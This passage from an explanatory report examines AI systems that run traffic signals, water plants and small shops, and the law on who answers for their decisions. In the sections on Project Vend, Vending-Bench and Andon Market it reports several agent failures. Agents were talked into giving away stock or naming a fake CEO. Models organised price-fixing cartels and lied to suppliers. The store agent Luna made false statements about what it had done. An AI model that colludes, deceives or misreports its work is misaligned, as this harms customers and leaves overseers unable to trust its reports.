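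Pittsburgh has better evidence, although its system, Surtrac, plans ahead and is not a learned controller. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system treats an intersection like a machine with a list of jobs. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and the software groups them into clusters and looks for the order that causes the least total delay. It can revise this plan every second, and it sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the traffic coming their way. The ordinary signal controller still enforces the shortest and longest permitted phases and the safe changeover between them, so a bad plan can delay drivers but should not give two conflicting streams of traffic a green light.

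The developers tested Surtrac in 2012 at nine intersections. The old signals already had detectors and used timing plans optimised for the rush hours, so this was a harder test than Tongzhou's. Drivers timed the 12 busiest routes in March under the old system and again in June under Surtrac. *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013) reports that travel time fell by 25.8% on average and waiting time by 40.6%, although traffic was about 5% heavier in June. Stops fell by only 9% in the evening rush. Some routes got worse at certain times of day, generally those the old plans had favoured.

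The department was summarising the developers' own results. Other researchers later studied 23 intersections in Pittsburgh with Surtrac switched on and off, which is a fairer test than comparing March with June, though the developers helped them collect the data. Drivers made fewer stops and several routes became faster, but the midday speed fell on one street.

### Google's advice to traffic engineers

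Google's Green Light leaves more decisions to people than any of the other systems. It uses movement data from phones to infer how a signal works, then looks for small improvements, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. City engineers review each recommendation and enter the change themselves, because the software has no connection to the signals. Not needing a connection also makes it quick to adopt, and Boston had it working within weeks.

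Franklin-Hodge reports that Boston has changed more than a quarter of its 900 signals on Google's advice, and that delay at the changed intersections fell by 13% on average. At about a third of the locations, however, the city reversed the change because it had not helped or had made things worse. Engineers had reviewed each of these recommendations and found it reasonable, so cities need to measure the effects of a change after approving it. Few of these systems have a published failure rate.

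The promotional figures are higher. After changing 114 intersections, the City of Boston announced that unnecessary stops had fallen by up to 33% at certain congested ones. Google Research's *Green Light* reports a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions. The emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as a single type of vehicle. "Up to" figures describe the best cases, so the 13% average is a better guide for a city deciding whether to join.

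Google also measures the effects of its own advice, and Boston relies on those results because, like many cities, it lacks good automated traffic measurements. Google has an interest in favourable results, although the many reversals suggest that it isn't only trying to make its product look good. Its choice of intersections may also bias the results. Google selects those where it expects the largest improvement, and some of them, like the badly stocked products in Alibaba's pilot, might have improved anyway.

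The engineers' review catches errors that don't show up in the traffic data. Green Light sometimes gets the sequence of lights wrong at a complicated intersection. It may also recommend a longer cycle beside a railway station, which helps cars but keeps a large crowd of pedestrians waiting. Some of the opportunities it found in Boston turned out to be broken detectors. Since Green Light doesn't analyse the whole network, a change that shortens one queue may move the cars to a street with less room for them.

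Google says Green Light is live in 18 cities. Vancouver began a free pilot on 17 July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

### What the water operators keep

K-water's models at Hwaseong have more direct control than Green Light, because they change the plant's settings without an engineer entering them. According to Shin's presentation, the chemical dosing software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rain or excessive algae. It predicts a dose, sets the pump and corrects the dose as new readings arrive. For chlorine, it estimates how long the water will stay in the settling basins and how much of the chemical will evaporate on the way. The filter schedule takes account of electricity prices at different times of day, so the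 models are used to reduce costs as well as to clean water.

Other software in the same plant has less authority, so calling the whole plant autonomous is misleading. K-water says the energy system suggests operating plans and raises an alarm when power demand is about to exceed its target. The maintenance system detects faults and suggests causes.

Officials from Tokyo's waterworks visited Hwaseong in October 2024. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) records that human involvement in setting the chemical doses was minimal, but that the site still had 25 employees, who work shifts in teams of four. Asia Today's *[통합물관리, 미래를 연다②] 사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, a Korean newspaper report from May 2026, places K-water's 43 converted plants at the lowest of three levels on the company's own scale, where the highest is full autonomy. It describes the AI as working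 alongside the site staff.

Much of the staff's remaining work is physical. K-water hopes robots will be able to do 61% of routine equipment checks, according to Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*. The same report describes the current AI as assisting people and full autonomy as a goal for 2030.

This is hard to reconcile with Blue Dot Network's claim that the plant no longer relies on manual intervention in a crisis. The company still rates itself at the first of three levels, so it has presumably kept people in charge of emergencies. Most likely, the dosing system acts unless someone stops it, and the shift team can take over. But these accounts don't cover what the team may override or how often it does so, so an outsider can't be sure.

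The savings are uncertain too. K-water reports that chemical use fell by about 4%, while Blue Dot Network reports 14% for the same plant. Shin puts the total saving across all the plants at $6.79 million a year. The largest part, $3.15 million, comes from cheaper inspection, and only $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection. The sensors that detect failing motors seem to save more money than autonomous dosing, which receives most of the publicity.

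Asia Today reports that K-water's estimate of the annual saving had reached 11 billion won by 2025, and that converting the plants cost 48.1 billion. These figures suggest a good investment, but K-water has not published a comparison with similar plants that kept manual dosing, so a wet year or a change in chemical prices could account for part of the saving.

The 5% reduction in coagulant from Daejeon's automatic dosing system was still a forecast when the city announced the system, Asia Business Daily reported. The Korean company SK ecoplant announced in August 2024 that its software for wastewater plants and incinerators would start applying settings without operator intervention instead of only suggesting them. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* relies on the company's word for this.

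K-water signed its first export contract in April 2026, for a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that supplies about 380,000 households. According to the Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*, the work will proceed in phases and includes automating the chemical dosing. Busan Metropolitan City aims to complete its own AI plant in 2029. In June, 이 (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다*, reported plans to add generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to the systems at 44 Korean plants, where it would support operators on networks cut off from the internet. These are contracts and plans, so they aren't yet evidence of how well the systems work.

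### Forecasting power and controlling it

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, so it depended on automation long before machine learning. Generators adjust their output when the grid's frequency drifts, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. These devices act without a human operator, but they follow rules that engineers wrote and can test in advance.

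Machine learning is easier to introduce in forecasting than in direct control of the grid. Suppose a model predicts demand of 1,000 megawatts for tomorrow evening, and the grid operator schedules that much generation with another 80 megawatts in reserve. If demand reaches 1,050, the reserve covers the error at some extra cost. If a learned program can instead open breakers or change a generator's output directly, a wrong command takes effect before anyone can check it. When a line is disconnected, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them. "AI helps run the grid" could mean either arrangement.

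Forecasts can have more influence than their status as advice suggests. Grid operators use optimisation software to decide which power stations should run. If a forecast feeds directly into that software and staff accept the schedule every day without much thought, the forecasting model has a good deal of control over which stations run. A fair assessment of its delegation level should therefore include how often staff change the schedule.

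We can't confirm any case in which learned software directly controls the generators or breakers of a public grid, though utilities may be running trials they haven't publicised. The closest cases we can confirm are on the customer's side of the meter. Google's cooling software directly changed how much electricity its data centres used, and K-water's energy system recommends which pumps to run. Both affect demand, but neither sends commands to the grid.

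### Agents in city offices

AI agents in government mostly handle information. Boston's chief information officer uses an agent from the AI company Anthropic to analyse city data and inform policy, according to PYMNTS, a business news outlet. The analysis only advises officials, but it can still affect residents. If officials used an analysis of complaints to decide which pavements to repair, for example, they would favour the neighbourhoods that complain most.

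PYMNTS also reports that Virginia used agents to scan its regulations, cut permit processing time by nearly 80% and found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. Officials still have to change a rule after an agent flags it, so it is unclear how much the software contributed to these results.

The World Economic Forum judged half of the 70 government functions it mapped to be ready for agents now. Managing appointments, validating documents and providing public information ranked highest. This is an opinion about where agents could work, not a count of functions that already use them. Errors in these tasks also vary in seriousness. A wrong appointment is a nuisance, but rejecting a valid birth certificate could delay someone's benefits for weeks.

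Preparation for such errors seems to lag behind plans to use agents. PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting them down.

Abu Dhabi often features in discussions of AI-run cities, but much of the talk is about the future. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi* (2026) covers a panel held there in September, at which Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the voice assistant Siri, described a resident whose medical condition entitles her to special transport. Her personal agent could show the city a doctor's digital certificate, and the city could issue a travel pass without seeing her medical records. This would be useful, and would give an agent a part in deciding who receives a public service, but nobody on the panel presented it as a working system.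 Official titles are also poor evidence of what an agent does, even in Albania, which has made an AI system a minister.

The table rates the evidence for each system's performance, which may be weak even where the system is clearly in use.

| Service | Decision | Delegation level | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals, Hangzhou | Signal timing | Probably acts unless stopped | Weak: company claims and a speed figure with no stated method |
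| Traffic signals, Tongzhou | Timing of single intersections or the whole area | Probably acts unless stopped | Weak: official figures, compared with fixed timings |
| Traffic signals, Shanghai | Diagnosing problems and retiming signals | Unclear, probably advises in most cases | Weak: official figures from one intersection |
| Traffic signals, Pittsburgh | When to change phase | Acts unless stopped or acts alone, within the signal controller's limits | Fairly good: developers' field test and a later on-off comparison, but not a learned system |
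| Traffic signals, Boston | Small changes to timing plans | Advises | Moderate: average effect and reversals published, but Google did the measuring |
| Water treatment, Hwaseong | Chemical doses, valves, paddles, sludge and filters | Probably acts unless stopped | Moderate on what it controls, weak on savings |
| Energy use, Hwaseong | Which pumps to run | Advises | Weak: company's own estimates |
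| Public power grids | Demand forecasts | Advises | Not assessed: no specific deployment confirmed |
| Public power grids | Commands to generators and breakers | No learned control confirmed | None |
| City administration, Boston | Analysis of city data for policy | Advises | Weak: one second-hand report of use, no results |
| City administration, Abu Dhabi | Helping residents prove that they qualify for services | None yet | None: a proposal from a panel discussion |

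## Can an AI agent run a business on its own?

Amazon's software decides how many coats to buy, and K-water's decides how much coagulant to add, but neither hires anyone, answers complaints or looks for new suppliers. AI agents can attempt all of these tasks, so since 2025 researchers have put them in charge of whole businesses, though very small ones. The agents have done many of a shopkeeper's tasks passably, but they have often lost money, and people have had to correct them.

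### How a business agent is built

A language model only produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to software tools. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. A program sends the model its standing instructions, the customer's message and some recent history. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a web search for suppliers. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the program calls the model again. In its next replies, the model might e-mail a wholesaler, set a new price at the checkout and answer the customer.

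An agent's standing instructions can be short. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes instructions telling the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

An AI agent running a business has trouble with memory because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the records from weeks of trading won't fit. The agent therefore writes notes and looks them up later. A rule it wrote in April will affect a decision in July only if the agent looks it up.

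An agent's tools determine how much it can do without people. An agent with access to the checkout can change prices on its own, but if it has no means of payment, a person has to approve every purchase. Some developers add a second agent as a manager. This agent runs in its own loop, sets targets for the first and exchanges messages with it.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also write e-mails to wholesalers and ask for help with physical tasks, but all these messages went to Andon Labs.

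Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful goods, but it was much worse at making money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came from selling tungsten cubes, an office craze, for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

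The agent, Claudius, also claimed for about a day to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what caused this or how the agent recovered. The company concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and models could fix most of the failures.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database, a proper web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It still could not pay for anything without human involvement. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

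The most prominent addition was a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved roughly eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up an item's full price, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

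Procedures helped more. Developers told Claudius to research the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and its employees had begun to tire of haggling.

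Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Journalists who tested a similar machine at the Wall Street Journal talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

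### A simulated year of vending

Office experiments are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current version in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

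Each agent starts with $500. In February 2026 Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By August Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Several agents competed against each other in that run, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the February scores. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. It calculated this from what the simulation allows, not from people playing it, but the figure suggests that the best agents still miss most of the available profit.

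The competitive version has produced the most worrying behaviour. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, describes five later runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 went ahead even though it had written in its reasoning that the plan was technically collusion.

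In the run that Opus 5 won, its rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, recounts that Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

Each seller can make more money, at least briefly, by undercutting the others. Suppose three sellers compete for 300 customers a day, who each buy one bottle from whoever is cheapest and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes a profit of 65 cents a bottle on 100 bottles, or $65. A seller who drops to $2.14 makes 64 cents a bottle on all 300, or $192, and the others earn nothing until they respond.

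According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that also draws on TechCrunch, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Without being told to, Opus 5 became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also lied to suppliers about having better offers. Customers are better off when a cartel breaks down, but a company could still be prosecuted for making the agreement.

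Nobody knows how far this would carry over to a real business. The score counts only money, so it doesn't penalise price-fixing, and a model might behave differently if it treated the exercise as a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. It is some comfort that the models differed, and that GPT-5.5 turned the cartels down. A company would be wise to test its particular model for price-fixing before letting it set prices.

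### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in Cow Hollow, a well-off part of San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna runs the shop through e-mail, a phone line and security cameras. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

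The founders were right. Luna ordered too many scented candles and at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. It estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. After about five months, total revenue was around $20,000, or about $130 a day. etailment, a German retail news site, reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left and the bill for the AI model had also reached about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25.

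The true loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, so five months cost $37,500. If Luna's budget had covered both the rent and the model bill, only about $2,500 of what it spent would have been left for stock, decoration and the wages of two full-time workers, so Andon Labs must have paid for some of this separately.

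In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In Stan's account, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The agent was acting as an adviser, and Andon Labs' question practically suggested the advice, but news outlets reported in their headlines that an AI had fired a human.

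Accounts differ on how Luna handled the lateness before that. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, while etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. The two accounts may cover different workers or periods. Both describe Luna as lenient, and Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

At Andon Market, people were involved in much more than the dismissal, although Petersson describes this way of running a business as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026).

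| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the decor and commissioned a muralist | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Stock | Chose and ordered goods, set prices | Unpacked, displayed and looked after them |
| Employment | Advertised jobs, interviewed and chose staff | Employed the staff legally and guaranteed their pay |
| Shifts | Wrote the rota | Arranged pay for cancelled shifts and corrected breaches of labour law |
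| Sales | Took orders by telephone and processed payments | Showed customers how to use the telephone |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, gives the agent more credit. It says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. Luna isn't a reliable source, though. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

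A clerk named Felix Carson had a different impression. He told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

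Andon Labs runs a Stockholm café in a similar way. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

### Could a person have done better?

A human manager could easily have lost money at Luna's shop too, because it was new and had a high rent and no regular customers. The model bill also looks less extravagant beside the roughly $20,000 that a full-time manager on $23 an hour would have cost over the same five months.

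Luna's individual decisions are harder to excuse. It charged nearly double for a common paperback, which most booksellers would know not to do. An SFGate reporter, also quoted by Slashdot, had to order a soda from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter, and Luna mistook his request for one about a lollipop. Petersson concedes that a person would have dealt with the lateness sooner, and his company estimates that a good human strategy would far outperform any agent in the simulation.

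A fair test would give a person the same budget and a similar shop nearby, preferably with several shops of each kind. Andon Labs has published no such comparison. The company makes money by testing AI models, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform that runs its businesses, so it has a commercial interest in making autonomous companies look feasible. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. That seems too harsh, given how many embarrassing results the company has released, but the publicity does affect the figures. Some of the $20,000 presumably came from people curious about the AI who would never have visited an ordinary gift shop.

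### From one shop to a large company

A small shop is a good place to discover how agents fail over months of work. An agent in a large company could also forget a policy, believe a customer's unsupported claim or agree to an illegal contract, and the mistakes would cost more there. Some remedies have worked in the shops, including checklists and separate departments, and large companies already have plenty of both.

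We can learn much less from profits and losses, because with only one shop we can't tell a bad manager from a bad location. Amazon, by contrast, could compare thousands of products under each buying policy. Luna's poor pricing also isn't evidence against the learned systems that order stock at Amazon and Alibaba. Those systems make one kind of decision, using enormous amounts of data, and don't have to work out whether an object on the floor is a coaster.

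The shops also had far more human attention than a chain with a thousand branches could give each one. At Andon Market, a clerk can ignore a silly instruction, and a team of engineers can read the conversation logs of a single agent. If every branch of a chain used the same model, many might make the same mistake in the same week, a risk Anthropic warned of after the first phase of Project Vend. Putting another agent in charge may not help much if it runs on the same model. Seymour Cash, for example, approved most of the favours that Claudius asked for.

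## Who is answerable when the system decides?

At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna chose the stock and picked the staff, but Andon Labs had to sign the lease and employ the workers because software can't own property, make a contract in its own name or pay damages. A person or an organisation must therefore answer in law for what a system decides. Shareholders, regulators, dismissed workers and people hurt in accidents use different laws, so they can hold different people or organisations responsible.

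### Companies need human directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the management or direction of a board, whose members must all be natural persons, meaning human beings. A company's certificate of incorporation may give the board's powers to someone else, but the statute refers to a "person or persons", so this exception doesn't obviously allow software to hold those powers.

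A company in the United Kingdom needs only one human director, and the official note to the *Companies Act 2006* explains that the others may be companies. Parliament passed a near-total ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it was not in force when the law firm Burness Paull wrote *Appointing and resigning company directors*. If the only human director resigns or dies, the government can order the company to appoint another. Ignoring the order is an offence, according to Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?*. Software can't be a director because it isn't a legal person.

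Directors may let software order stock or set prices, but they still have to supervise. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's main risks and to respond to warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

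The Delaware corporation statute does not expressly forbid a board to pass its duty of oversight to software, but the duty belongs to the directors, who must be people. A utility's board could use a model to scan the plant's alarms, for example, but the board would still have to check whether the model worked and deal with what it flagged. The duty gives outsiders little protection, because shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness, and any damages normally go to the company.

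Some scholars would relax the requirement that directors be human. Stephen Bainbridge, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), argued that specialist firms should be able to serve as a company's board. Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that American companies should also have the option of appointing AI directors. Unlike a specialist firm, an AI director has no money that a court can take and no reputation to lose. Its duties would therefore mean little unless its provider or an insurer accepted liability for its decisions, and then the provider or insurer would be answerable.

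### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could run a company with no people in it. The company would be a limited liability company, or LLC, which has members instead of shareholders and doesn't need a board. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She gives the company some property and then resigns. The LLC is still a legal person that can own things, make contracts and sue, and it is now controlled by a program that isn't a legal person itself.

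Bayern's argument depends on whether an LLC can survive the resignation of its founder and only member. Under a uniform act that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that existing LLC laws do not give software this route to legal personhood. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), agreed with Bayern but was alarmed, because such a company could be useful to criminals and nobody could jail it. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, since they compete for companies' registrations.

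Scherer seems more likely to be right about what a judge would do, because it would be odd to read laws about members' rights and duties as permission to have no members. But courts do not seem to have decided the question, and Bayern has also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each technically has a member. Such a company would still have practical problems, because banks, landlords and tax offices usually ask for a named human.

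If it worked, someone harmed by the company could sue it and take whatever it owned. She could also sue the founder, who might still be liable for a reckless design after resigning. There would be nobody else to pursue. The retailers and utilities described so far, by contrast, all have owners, boards or public officials, and the difficulty is deciding which of them should answer.

### Provider and deployer in the EU

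The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A city that develops its own AI system for traffic signals and uses it is both provider and deployer.

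The provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must manage its risks, test and document it, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and check that any data it supplies suits the system's purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

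Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own brand, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, a waterworks that buys a model to forecast how much chlorine to order, then connects it to an alarm that protects the public from unsafe water, may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

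Two of the high-risk categories cover most of the systems discussed here, though neither covers Amazon's ordering software. The employment category includes software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing, monitoring or evaluating people, and for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

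It is less clear whether K-water's dosing software would count as high-risk if a European utility used it. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A badly wrong dose could make people ill, so the software seems to qualify. But the Act's introductory text describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or the infrastructure itself and are not necessary for the service to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the software that controls a pump might not be high-risk even though the alarm that monitors the pump is. This would be a strange result, and regulators may well reject it.

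None of these high-risk duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for both categories. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The dates were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

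According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use on the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone. Systems for public authorities must comply even if their design does not change, though the 2024 text gave them until August 2030. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that legislators postponed them without fixing this.

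The Act also does little for anyone who has already been harmed. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it, but the money doesn't go to the victim.

### Can software dismiss a worker?

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

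A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers from Britain and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers sued. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. The appeal court found that the review was little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown, for example, what qualified the reviewers to judge. It ordered Uber to explain its decisions.

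The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. It bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Workers can also have a person review significant decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

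Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report that cites EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight member states, including Germany, had not published a draft. In most of the EU, a driver who loses her account therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR and older national laws.

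The directive also covers only platforms. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. A supermarket that uses similar software to discipline its cashiers would normally not be covered.

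California's No Robo Bosses Act covers the supermarket but leaves out many of the drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the software and that a person checked the result.

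In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's output to dismiss her. A reviewer who checked only the time cards would have missed the leave.

The Act doesn't define "primarily". It sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation and gives workers no direct right to sue, although another California law may let them enforce it on the state's behalf. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the procedure, which helps workers considerably. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California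 Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered independent contractors and decisions such as hiring and promotion.

The new law did not yet apply when Luna recommended letting a worker go. If the same thing happened in August 2027, Andon Labs would probably have to corroborate the recommendation and send the worker a written notice. Corroboration would be easy, given the worker's record of lateness. The worker would still lose the job, but would know Luna's part in the decision.

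### What an injured person has to prove

A pedestrian or water customer usually doesn't know what software a city or utility uses, let alone whether it works. The EU rewrote its Product Liability Directive in 2024 partly to help people in this position. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

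The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider that a product keeps learning after its sale, so a supplier is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the system learned the dangerous behaviour on its own.

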